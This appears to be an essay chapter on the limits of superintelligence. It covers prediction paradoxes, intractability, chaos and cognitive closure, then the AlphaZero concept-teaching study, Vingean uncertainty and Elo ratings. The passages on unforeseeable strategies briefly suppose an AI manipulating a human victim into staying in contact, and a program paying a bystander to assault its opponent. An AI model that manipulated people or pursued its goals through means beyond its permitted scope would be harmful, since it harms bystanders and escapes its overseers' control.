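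People can also react to a forecast without defeating it. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can publish a correct election forecast even if voters change their minds on reading it. Let x be the share of the vote that the pollster announces, and g(x) the share that the candidate gets once voters have heard it. Both lie between 0 and 1, so g(x) − x is zero or more when x is 0, and zero or less when x is 1. If small changes in x cause only small changes in g(x), the difference must be zero for some x from 0 to 1, and the pollster who announces that x is correct. This argument doesn't apply to the contrarian at lunch, who can defeat the predictor because there are no intermediate options between soup and salad.

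Alan Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem works in a similar way. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and programmers would like a checker that could always tell them which. If they had one, they could write a second program that reads the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program will finish when it runs on its own text. The second program runs forever if the result is "yes" and stops if the result is "no". When the second program runs on its own text, the checker is wrong about it, so no such checker can exist.

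This program contains a copy of the checker, so it can work out the forecast without being told. A human who wanted to defy a superintelligence in the same way would have to simulate its reasoning, and a superintelligence that a human could simulate would hardly be beyond human understanding. Turing's theorem also allows a checker to be right about countless particular programs. The theorem applies only to computers, so a being with powers that no computer has might settle the question for every ordinary program, though not for programs that could consult that being.

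Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, extended results of this kind to anything that observes, predicts or remembers. He starts with the set U of all the histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. X gives the device's setup in each history, including the question it has to answer, and Y gives its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ be some fact about the world that can vary, such as tomorrow's temperature. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x with this property:

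in every history where X = x, Y = 1 if and only if Γ = γ

In other words, someone can set the device up to answer "is Γ equal to γ?" and rely on the answer.

No device can infer everything, because no device can infer its own answer. To do so, it would need a setup in which it always correctly answered the question "is your answer no?" If its answer Y is 1 for yes and −1 for no, Y would have to equal −Y, which is impossible for either value. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, calls some proofs of this kind "almost trivial". They extend the paradox of Epimenides, the Cretan who said that all Cretans were liars.

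The same question can also be posed as one about the future state of the universe. Suppose a computer in a deterministic universe must answer a question at noon. Take all the states the universe could be in at noon with "yes" on the computer's screen, and let H be the set of states these will have turned into by six o'clock. The computer is asked whether the universe will be outside H at six. If it answers "yes", the universe will be inside H. If it answers "no", the universe will be outside H, because in classical physics two different states never turn into the same one. Either answer is wrong, and would be even if somebody had typed the correct answer into the computer's program.

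The theorem does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or limited computing power, and it applies equally to a device that answers after the event. Wolpert concludes that Laplace was wrong, "in a limited sense", to think that a great enough intelligence could predict the whole future of a clockwork universe. That sense is quite limited, for three reasons. The proof assumes that the device is part of the universe, so it does not apply to a demon watching from outside. The questions a device cannot answer may have nothing to do with anything we want to know. And in Wolpert's framework, for any given fact, some possible device can infer it. A second computer could answer the question about H, although there would be some other question it could not answer.

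Another of Wolpert's theorems shows that two devices cannot both infer each other if they are independent, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If they could, there would be a setup of the first in which it always gave the same answer as the second (Y₁ = Y₂), and a setup of the second in which it always gave the opposite answer to the first (Y₂ = −Y₁). Because the devices are independent, some history contains both setups, and in that history Y₁ = −Y₁, which is impossible. So two independent agents could not both predict each other infallibly, whether both are superintelligences or one is a human.

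### Problems that take too long

Wolpert also criticises a common way of formalising knowledge, which implies that anyone who knows a fact knows everything that follows from it. Suppose somebody multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells you the result. According to this theory, you now know both primes without calculating anything. An omniscient being would know them, but any other agent has to work them out, which takes time.

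Mathematicians can prove that some problems take a very long time to solve. One is generalised chess, played on an n-by-n board with more pieces as n grows. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that the number of steps needed to find perfect moves grows exponentially with the size of the board in the worst case. The proof doesn't apply to ordinary chess, because its board has a fixed size and a big enough table could list the best move in every position. Suppose each extra row doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster could then handle only about ten more rows in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand, and a computer a million times faster could handle about twenty more.

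The theorem covers every possible program, including those only a superintelligence could write. But it concerns perfect play in the worst case, and an agent does not need perfect play to beat us. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for about two decades without solving the game. The theorem also applies only to conventional computers, and nobody has yet proved that a quantum computer would need exponential time too.

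Many problems that people call intractable have not been proved to be so. Nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, even on a conventional computer. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that would let a large quantum computer do it quickly. Someone who claims that a superintelligence could not factor a large number on a conventional computer is relying on the fact that many clever people have tried and failed, which is evidence about human ability.

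### Pinball and the weather

An agent with unlimited time to calculate would still need data, and in a chaotic system small errors in the data grow exponentially. Heninger (2023) works through an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, published by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The pinball table is idealised, with no slope or friction, and has three round discs at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing between the discs for as long as possible.

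Let R be the radius of each disc and L the width of the gap between two discs. Suppose the ball is travelling along a line that passes at a distance b from a disc's centre. Let θ be the angle between this line and the line from the disc's centre to the point of impact. Then b = R sin θ, so a small error db in the ball's path causes an error dθ = db / (R cos θ) in the angle. The bounce doubles this error, because the ball leaves the disc at the same angle at which it arrived. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, the error in its path is at least

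2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L / R) db

Heninger takes R to be 2 cm and L to be 5 cm, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

Heninger starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres in the ball's position, about the width of an atom. After 12 bounces, the error is 5¹² times as large, or 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that ought to hit the middle of a disc might miss it. Measuring the position more precisely would not help, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would then make the ball's velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces.

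Better instruments extend the forecast only a little. Suppose the error grows tenfold per bounce and we can tolerate an error of 1 cm. If we know the ball's position to within a hundredth of a millimetre, we can forecast three bounces. Measuring a thousand times more precisely lets us forecast six, and another thousandfold improvement lets us forecast nine. At Heninger's fivefold rate, each thousandfold improvement would add about four bounces.

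The weather is the best-known chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson report that forecasts for the next few days have steadily improved, but that beyond about ten days, simulations do worse than looking up the usual weather for the place. Knowing the usual weather is still useful, and in many chaotic systems we can similarly predict how often something will happen without predicting when. A superintelligence might do this better than we can. In other chaotic systems, the statistics also change unpredictably, so even this method fails.

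### "A superintelligence would find a way"

People often respond to limits like these by saying that a superintelligence would find a way. They may mean that it would do what seems impossible, or that it would get what it wanted by other means.

Whether the agent could get around a limit depends on the limit. It could not tell the contrarian what he will have for lunch, because whatever it announced would be wrong. To play perfect generalised chess quickly, it would need a kind of machine that the theorem does not cover. It has the best chance against limits from physics, because our textbooks may not have the laws exactly right. But anyone who expects it to forecast a hundred bounces needs a reason to think the textbooks are wrong about that limit. The agent's intelligence is not such a reason, because it can only help the agent find a loophole if one exists.

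It could often succeed another way. Heninger himself explains that professionals get high scores at pinball by catching the ball with the flippers and aiming it at a ramp that earns a lot of points and brings the ball back. They mostly avoid the chaotic parts of the table. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* complains that Heninger has not shown any ceiling on how well people can play, and that his conclusions would be the same whether the figure were 13 bounces or 1,200. The complaint is a little unfair, because an error the width of an atom becomes visible surprisingly soon, but the reader is right that we can't infer anything about scores from the figure.

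Heninger also claims that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Casinos are a counterexample, because they reliably make money without predicting where a roulette ball will land. A reader of Heninger and Johnson points out that besides forecasting the weather, we find ways to cope with whatever weather comes, such as building roofs. Another reader adds that someone with a trustworthy superintelligent adviser would ask it for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable, rather than asking it for those predictions.

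An agent that can intervene in a chaotic system may not need long forecasts. Suppose again that the error in the ball's path grows tenfold with each bounce, but a player can now measure the ball and nudge it before every bounce. If each nudge puts the ball back on course to within a hundredth of a millimetre, the error grows to only a tenth of a millimetre before the next nudge corrects it. The ball can stay on course indefinitely, even though nobody could have forecast its path without the nudges. Chaos even helps the player, because it magnifies small pushes as well as small errors. Others in the discussion observe, however, that the agent has to keep intervening, and that less intelligent agents steering the same system may be able to cancel its pushes.

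Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the human brain might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. That may be true of precise, long-term control, but con men succeed without predicting exactly what their victims will think next week. One reader finds it mildly reassuring that an agent might need constant contact with its victim, since a nature retreat would then be enough to clear the victim's mind. However, the agent might persuade the victim not to break contact.

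The most important reply in the discussion is that Heninger and Johnson combine the question of whether there are things a superintelligence cannot do with the separate question of whether there is "ample headroom" above humans, so that it could vastly outperform us in nearly every domain. Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks do have such headroom. The commenter imagines an AI system that can do whatever ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do working together at a hundred times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies. This system would not be omniscient and could not forecast the thirteenth bounce in Heninger's game, but it would still be far better than us at almost everything else, which would decide most contests.

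## Could it grasp things that no human ever could?

The ten trillion workers in the commenter's example are faster and more numerous than we are, but each only thinks thoughts that a clever person could think. A superintelligence might also have thoughts that no person could have. Extra time and a patient teacher would not help us understand them, because we would lack the concepts and could not acquire them.

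The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the usual definition of this condition, cognitive closure, in 1989. A kind of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property or theory.

### Rats and prime numbers

McGinn, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor all argue from the limits of other species. Chomsky's example is that rats can learn quite complicated mazes, but not one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered fork, because they cannot acquire the concept of a prime number. Our brains evolved too, so presumably some things are beyond us in the same way. Chomsky called the questions we can make progress on "problems" and the ones beyond us "mysteries".

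Chomsky also gave a reason that doesn't depend on the analogy. Children learn a language quickly from little evidence because their minds are built to consider only some of the possible languages. A mind needs such leanings to learn anything, but they will also leave some things beyond its grasp. Fodor argued similarly in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that if our make-up restricts which concepts we can have, there are thoughts we cannot think. But a leaning that makes some things easy to learn need not make others impossible. Mathematicians, for example, work comfortably in eleven dimensions even though we picture space in three.

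McGinn went further and named some mysteries, the main one being how the brain produces consciousness. He argued that we could not discover what connects the two, because we can observe only consciousness when we look inward and only neurons when we study the brain.

Daniel Dennett objected that rats are not puzzled by prime numbers. They can understand neither the question nor the answer, whereas we understand the question about consciousness well enough for it to bother us. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) he asked for a clear case of a creature that is baffled by a question and would still be baffled by the true answer. Uriah Kriegel argued in 2003 that there could be no such case, because it is incoherent to suppose that we understand a problem but could not, even in principle, understand its solution.

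Edward's chess example looks like the case Dennett wanted. The child understood his own question about why the player had resigned, but he would apparently never follow the answer. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, replies to Dennett and Kriegel differently. He separates linguistic from non-linguistic closure, and argues that their objection does not apply to an analogy based on the non-linguistic closure of animals. That seems right. If something is beyond us as prime numbers are beyond rats, we have no words for it and can't ask about it. But this defence is awkward for McGinn, because we ask about consciousness and free will all the time. It also means that no puzzle we are aware of could be an example of the rat's kind of closure.

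### Wolpert's paramecium

Wolpert's essay *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022, revised 2024) is about this more thorough kind of closure. His example is the paramecium, a single-celled organism that navigates by sensing chemicals and lacks even the idea of a question. Wolpert asks whether there are other tools of thought, as basic as questions and answers and just as necessary for understanding reality, that we could never imagine. He excludes facts that are merely out of reach, like the number of cells in a particular dinosaur. He also excludes Gödel's and Turing's theorems, because if we can prove that we lack some piece of knowledge, we can at least conceive of having it.

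Wolpert expects such limits partly because the human brain uses more energy, weight for weight, than almost any other organ. Natural selection should therefore have left us with the least intelligence that would keep foragers alive on the savanna, and we would have the abilities needed for a complete science only by luck. But we have developed particle physics, which foragers had no use for either. Wolpert acknowledges this difficulty, and suggests that language, writing and technology reinforced one another and extended our abilities well beyond what survival required. He doubts, however, that they gave us any wholly new kind of ability.

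Wolpert is also struck by the form of our mathematics. Every proof is a finite series of sentences, and every sentence is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human speech has the same form. An ant that could think only in pheromone trails might feel lucky that the universe can be described in them, just as we might feel lucky that it can be described in the one format we are good at. Mathematicians do study infinitely long sentences, but Wolpert replies that they do so using finite ones, which only point at the infinite ones. In the terms used here, mathematicians designate the infinite sentences without grasping them.

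If he is right, a superintelligence running on a digital computer would have the same limitation, because everything the computer stores is also a finite string of symbols. The argument gives some reason to think no mind of this type could understand all of reality, but no reason to think such a machine would understand more of it than we could.

Wolpert's statistical argument is easier to test. None of the other species that have ever lived, which he puts in the billions, could fully understand physical reality, because none could understand all of our science. If we treat these species as a sample, he says, a crude calculation similar to Laplace's rule of succession makes it overwhelmingly likely that we can't fully understand physical reality either.

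The rule applies when something has happened on all of the n occasions observed so far. Let p be the unknown chance of its happening on any one occasion, and suppose that before we saw any evidence, every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The chance of n occurrences in a row is pⁿ, so the chance of another one is

∫₀¹ pⁿ⁺¹ dp ÷ ∫₀¹ pⁿ dp = [1/(n + 2)] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

After one occurrence this is 2/3, and after ten it is 11/12. After a billion, the chance of an exception is about one in a billion.

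The rule assumes that we have no reason to expect the next case to differ from the earlier ones. Laplace used it to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow, but added that anyone who knew some astronomy should give a very different figure. We know a lot about how humans differ from other species. None of the billions of other species has written a book, so the same calculation would make it almost certain that humans haven't either. Whatever allows us to write books may well also help us understand physics.

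The sample has other faults. It gives an oak tree the same weight as a chimpanzee. Related species inherit the same limitations, so 300,000 species of beetle are far from 300,000 independent observations. Wolpert also judges each species by whether it understands our science, a test that we cannot fail. If we count only the other species known to have language and science, n is 0 and the rule gives a probability of 1/2, which just expresses ignorance.

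Wolpert uses a finite string of symbols to argue that such strings may miss most of reality, so something his essay misses might refute it. He accepts this and compares himself to mathematicians, who have known since Gödel that a system like ordinary set theory cannot prove its own consistency (unless it is inconsistent), but trust their theorems anyway. Similarly, physicists sit on sofas even though quantum mechanics allows a minute chance that a lion will appear beside them. The mere possibility of a refutation is no reason to reject an argument, which is a good answer to the charge of self-refutation. But by the same reasoning, we shouldn't believe that there are thoughts beyond us merely because there could be.

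Wolpert ends with six ways in which we might find out. We could build a computer more powerful than any Turing machine, or extend our minds with implants and other devices. We could also ask whales or communities of trees (if we learn to talk to them), extraterrestrials, our genetically engineered descendants, or future AI systems. He expects successors with far greater cognitive abilities to arrive within 50 to 100 years and thinks we will probably go extinct soon afterwards, so he suggests asking them before we do.

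If they said yes, we would have only their word for it, as with Davidson's Saturnian translator. Wolpert also expects AI systems to make agreements through "smart contracts", programs that enforce themselves, and he argues that nobody will be able to compute the results, even in theory. But his argument relies on Turing's theorem, which applies to AI systems as much as to us. A market can be unpredictable even if nobody in it has thoughts that a human couldn't have.

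### Baffling theories, tools and universal explainers

People often say that they don't understand something when they mean that it feels strange. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing the two. Representational closure would mean that we can never have a true theory of some part of the world, while psychological closure would mean only that we can't grasp the theory intuitively. They argue that McGinn needs the first but gives evidence only for the second. Boudry, in *Are there “mysteries” that will forever baffle us?*, illustrates the difference with quantum physics, whose predictions are extremely accurate even though physicists find the theory baffling.

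A person can represent something without understanding it, as a clerk would who perfectly copied the air conditioner's blueprint. But physicists can apply quantum theory to new cases, work out what would happen if something were different, and notice each other's mistakes. By that standard they understand it very well, however it feels to them. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction defeats McGinn's inference, but it leaves open whether there are things we could not represent at all.

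In *The End of Science?* (2020), written with Taner Edis, they argued that asking what an unaided brain can do is misleading. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but most can with a pencil. Telescopes, notation, computers and the division of labour also extend our minds, and we can combine these aids in endless ways. The paper concludes that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should show that no combination of these aids would bring us closer to solving it.

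Nobody could show that some things are beyond every combination of humans and tools, or that some combination will always work. The more our tools do, the less obvious it is that we are the ones who understand. Somebody with a superintelligent assistant could get the answer to almost any question, but that alone would not give them the assistant's understanding.

The physicist David Deutsch holds the most optimistic view, claiming in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He draws on the fact that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. If he is right, a cleverer brain could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can add to both with machines. He thinks that supposing others could explain something we could never understand is much like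 believing in the supernatural.

The fact about computers isn't enough to establish Deutsch's conclusion. With enough extra memory, the chip in a washing machine could run any program, including a simulation of Einstein, but it still wouldn't understand physics. Likewise, a person could simulate a superintelligence with pencil and paper without understanding what it understands. So Deutsch also needs the claim that people can create any kind of explanation by guessing and criticising their guesses. The history of science gives this some support, because we have repeatedly explained things that once seemed inexplicable. But the claim has not been proved, and if Wolpert is right, we would not notice the explanations we had missed.

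### Does a finite mind have to fail?

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, looks for a proof that advanced AI will be beyond human understanding. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both fully accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it.

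One of Yampolskiy's arguments uses the pigeonhole principle, which states that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. A human mind has a finite number of possible states, and other minds could have far more. He concludes that we could never fully understand those minds. The principle does imply that we could not have a different mental state for each of theirs.

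But we can understand something without having a separate thought for each of its states. A row of 300 coins can show heads and tails in 2³⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet it is easy to understand. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ ways to choose two twenty-digit numbers to multiply. No one has memorised the products, but a ten-year-old who has learned long multiplication can work out any of them on paper, because the method is far shorter than a table of the products. Whether we could understand a machine depends on whether it has a similarly short description, and we cannot tell that from the number of its states.

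Yampolskiy argues separately that an AI's decision may have no short description. We can encode any decision, together with the data and the model behind it, as a whole number. No method can compress every number without losing information, since there are fewer short strings than long ones. So, he argues, an AI system could not explain every decision in fewer words than presenting the whole model would take.

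This has the same weakness as Pierucci and colleagues' counting argument, because a machine that makes good decisions does not make them at random. Also, an explanation can leave out nearly everything and still be true. Yampolskiy imagines a network that uses a hundred facts about each mortgage applicant. If the bank reports all hundred weights, the applicant learns nothing useful, and if it reports only the top two, he says, the explanation is inaccurate. But the bank could accurately tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned £3,000 more. Yampolskiy himself gives the example of a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves, which fully justifies the move without describing how the program works.

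He also compares us to finite automata, a weak class of automata with a fixed number of states and no other memory. A finite automaton cannot always tell whether the brackets in a string balance. If it has 50 states and can read anywhere from 1 to 51 opening brackets, at least two of those numbers must leave it in the same state. If those numbers are 7 and 19, for example, and seven closing brackets follow, it must give the same answer in both cases, although the brackets balance only in the first. A machine with unlimited memory can count the brackets, however many there are.

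However, no real computer has unlimited memory, so a superintelligence would also be a finite automaton, though a much bigger one. People can also use a pencil to count brackets they can't keep track of in their heads. Yampolskiy accepts most of this and writes that people would fail "in practice" even if they belong to the same class as a superintelligence in theory.

He also cites Arthur Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem, which grew out of the question of whether humans could understand software as intelligent as a human. Charlesworth says it implies that no agent, natural or artificial, can meet a rigorous, deductive version of the requirement that it comprehend itself. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could not explain itself, but people can explain why they took an umbrella without being able to describe how their brains work. The theorem also applies to humans and superintelligences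 alike, so it cannot show that a superintelligence is beyond human understanding.

Yampolskiy's weakest argument is about IQ. He predicts that humans could not grasp any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But the usual IQ scale is based on how a person ranks among others. On that scale, one person in 10²³ would score 250, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. We therefore can't infer from the absence of such people which concepts would require an IQ that high.

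### A proof of 10¹⁵ steps

The practical limits can be severe. A superintelligence might support its advice with a proof of 10¹⁵ steps, each as simple as 2 + 2 = 4. A human could in principle read the whole proof, but at one step per second it would take about 32 million years. If all eight billion of us shared the work, we could finish in about 35 hours, but none of us would understand the proof.

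Someone deciding whether to follow the advice has little reason to care whether the proof is impossible for humans to understand or would take them 32 million years to read. The difference matters more to someone who wants to learn from the machine, because a better idea can shorten a long proof. In 1987 the logician George Boolos described an inference whose proof in ordinary first-order logic needs more symbols than there are atoms in the universe. In second-order logic, which also allows general statements about properties, the proof takes about a page.

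We can't be sure that every long proof has a short version, and finding one might take a superintelligence. But the superintelligence could then try to teach us the idea that made the proof short.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Researchers have tried something like this in chess. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, became much stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found that many of its internal representations corresponded to human chess concepts (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts humans did not have and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

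They represented each concept as a direction in the activations of AlphaZero's neural network. When AlphaZero considers a position, it searches through possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. Let zₜ⁺ be the network's activations t moves into the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ its activations at the same point in a rejected line. The researchers looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as they could manage, such that

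v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

The vector then stands for something that the preferred line has more of throughout. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find things that AlphaZero was avoiding. They used only positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.

They then discarded all but about 17 of every thousand candidates. For each concept, they looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Next they checked whether they could reconstruct each remaining concept's vector better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, and dropped the 27.1% of remaining concepts that failed this test.

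The four human students included Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who have both been world champion. Each student tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then saw the lines AlphaZero preferred in those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or describe the concepts, and they counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

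The first three grandmasters solved 0, 4 and 3 of their 12 puzzles before the lesson, and 5, 7 and 5 of 12 afterwards. The fourth went from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. The four together improved from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

On average, the grandmasters solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. If each concept counts once, eight gains and two losses with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even so, an improvement of this size would probably not be luck. It is less clear that the grandmasters improved because they learned the concepts. They had no comparison group, whereas the AI students were compared with a group that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The grandmasters may have just learned to look for stranger moves.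 The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for such moves routinely.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance was the only difference, but it exposed the black king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and still stand better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". Anyone who plays chess can follow this explanation, because it uses only familiar ideas such as weaknesses and sacrifices.

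Schut and colleagues reply that any description in words is bound to resemble existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new word. That may be so, but they use "superhuman knowledge" to cover both new concepts and new ways of reasoning with old ones, and only the new concepts bear on closure. Their test of novelty doesn't separate the two, because it compares AlphaZero's games with human games, not with what humans can think.

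The 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues), describes a failed lesson on a concept that involved gaining space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but afterwards rejected its move in a similar puzzle because he saw a strong-looking reply for Black. The researchers concluded that he had not learned the concept, and suggested that it might be inherently difficult or need more examples. With four puzzles before the lesson and four after, a single lucky guess can hide a drop in score or produce an apparent improvement. The researchers also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose something else.

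The study is good evidence that people can learn some of what a superhuman program has discovered. It doesn't show how much, because the researchers first removed the concepts that their AI students had not been able to learn. That step would have removed any ideas AlphaZero has that resist teaching. The high rejection rate is not evidence that such ideas exist, because, as the researchers say, many of the candidates were already known to humans or applied to a single position. The researchers also looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network, so they would have missed any stored in a more complicated way.

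To look for closure, researchers would have to focus on concepts that one program can learn from another but that grandmasters fail to learn. They would then have to keep trying new examples and explanations for years, and even if the grandmasters kept failing, the cause might be poor teaching.

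## Can we predict that it will succeed without predicting what it will do?

Even after their lessons, the grandmasters found fewer than half of AlphaZero's moves, but any of them could have predicted that it would win a match. We can often predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it, which suggests a way to reason about agents whose thinking we can't follow.

Early in his career, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can write that a genius won the war, but can't include a strategy the author couldn't think of. Vinge came to expect the same problem outside fiction, writing that once we create intelligences greater than our own, the world will "pass beyond our understanding".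 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who wrote much of Arbital, accepted the point about strategies but disagreed with Vinge's conclusion about the world.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Deep Blue's programmers expected it to win, though they could not predict its exact moves. Anyone who could foresee all of its moves could play as well as it did. Arbital generalises this as Vinge's Principle, the principle that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones where perfect play is out of reach. Arbital uses the term Vingean uncertainty for being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take but fairly sure that it will reach its goal.

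Deep Blue's programmers had every reason to think that it would beat them, but much less reason to think that it would beat Kasparov. He had beaten it by four points to two in 1996 and lost the rematch by only one point.

We can predict the result of a game without being able to predict the moves. Arbital explains this with a hypothetical chess player called RandomBlue. In each position, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a decent chance against RandomBlue.

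Suppose in each of 40 positions you can narrow the choice to two moves but can't tell which is better, so you give each a probability of 50%. If Deep Blue always finds the better move, your probabilities are still reasonable, because you would be right half the time. RandomBlue, choosing between the two at random, will find the better move in all 40 positions only about once in a trillion games. The two players differ because Deep Blue's moves all serve one aim. You know that aim, but your separate forecasts for each position leave it out.

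How you react to a surprising move should also depend on who played it. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, you should usually suspect that you missed something and expect to lose sooner, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. This advice only applies if you already have good reason to trust the player.

Vinge's Principle has exceptions besides simple games like noughts and crosses. When a player in check has only one legal move, even a beginner can predict it, however strong the player is. You could also predict Deep Blue's next move by running a copy on a second computer, if both copies had the same time and made any random choices in the same way. You would then play as well as Deep Blue, but only with the computer's help, which is why Arbital restricts the principle to predictions "without machine aid".

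A related idea is that an agent is "cognitively uncontainable" if we can't think of all the strategies it might use. In the strong form of the idea, we wouldn't recognise some of its strategies as good ones even if we saw them in advance, like the eleventh-century reader with the air conditioner. Arbital points out that we can list all of an agent's strategies in noughts and crosses only if the agent is limited to moves in the game. A program that could reach the internet might offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

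Strategies we haven't foreseen give an agent more ways to reach its goal, so they make its success more likely. But they also make it harder to be confident that the agent won't do some particular thing while pursuing it.

### What a chess rating predicts

Chess players have a formula for predicting results without predicting moves. Arpad Elo devised the rating system that FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted in 1970. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

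1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. When d is 0, the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Somebody who didn't know how the knight moves could do this calculation.

An expected score of 0.91 can mean different chances of winning, because a draw counts as half a point. A player could average 0.91 by winning 91 games in 100 and losing 9, or by winning 82 and drawing 18.

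The formula works only if the ratings fit the results. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, tested it on about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2,000 and found it largely accurate. The main thing it ignores is that White moves first, an advantage worth about 35 points. Weaker players also do better against much stronger ones than the formula predicts. Berg's example is a player rated 2,400 who has White against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2,872. The formula gives the weaker player an expected score of about 0.06, but Berg's correction raises this to about 0.15. (He warns that the correction may be less reliable for someone as highly rated as Carlsen.)

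Among lower-rated players, results no longer matched what the ratings predicted. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) describes how FIDE corrected this in March 2024 by moving ratings between 1,000 and 2,000 closer together. A rating of 1,400 became 1,640, and 1,800 became 1,880. The gap between two such players shrank from 400 points to 240, and the stronger player's expected score fell from 0.91 to 0.80, although neither player's skill had changed.

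We should trust the figure for 800 points less than the figure for 400. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* describes a FIDE rule that treated any gap above 400 points as exactly 400 when calculating ratings. The pattern found among humans also may not hold for other players. Berg looked at nearly 100,000 games between superhuman chess programs and found that the weaker programs did worse than the formula predicted, the reverse of what he had found for people.

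### The drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines visiting an unfamiliar city, where a friend drives him to the airport. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport, and he would predict the same if his friend lived on the other side of town. To predict this, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to drive there and knows the city.

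A commenter replies that there is nothing strange about this. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many guests you have. The thermostat just responds to whatever pushes the temperature away from 20°C, which takes no intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who finds the forecast mysterious, and it also suggests when the forecast will fail. If you open all the windows in January, the heating may not be powerful enough to keep the room at 20°C, and you couldn't have learned that from its record over the summer.

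To forecast success, then, we need to know the agent's goal, have a record of its performance, and expect conditions like those in which it made the record. Elo's formula depends on all three. It doesn't help us predict the first game of a hustler who is trying to lose it. A newcomer without a record has no reliable rating. And we can't compare ratings from separate groups of players simply by subtracting them. A program rated 3,400 against other programs is not necessarily 528 points better than a human rated 2,872 against other humans, even if it would certainly win.

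These requirements are hard to meet for a superintelligence. Nobody has a record of one, and where its goal would come from is a large question in itself. Writers often assume instead that the agent greatly exceeds us, but we can't learn anything from that assumption about a machine somebody has built.

Even if we assume an agent is superintelligent, it may not get what it wants. It is still subject to the limits on computation and forecasting that apply to any physical agent, and if two superintelligences want incompatible things, at least one will fail.

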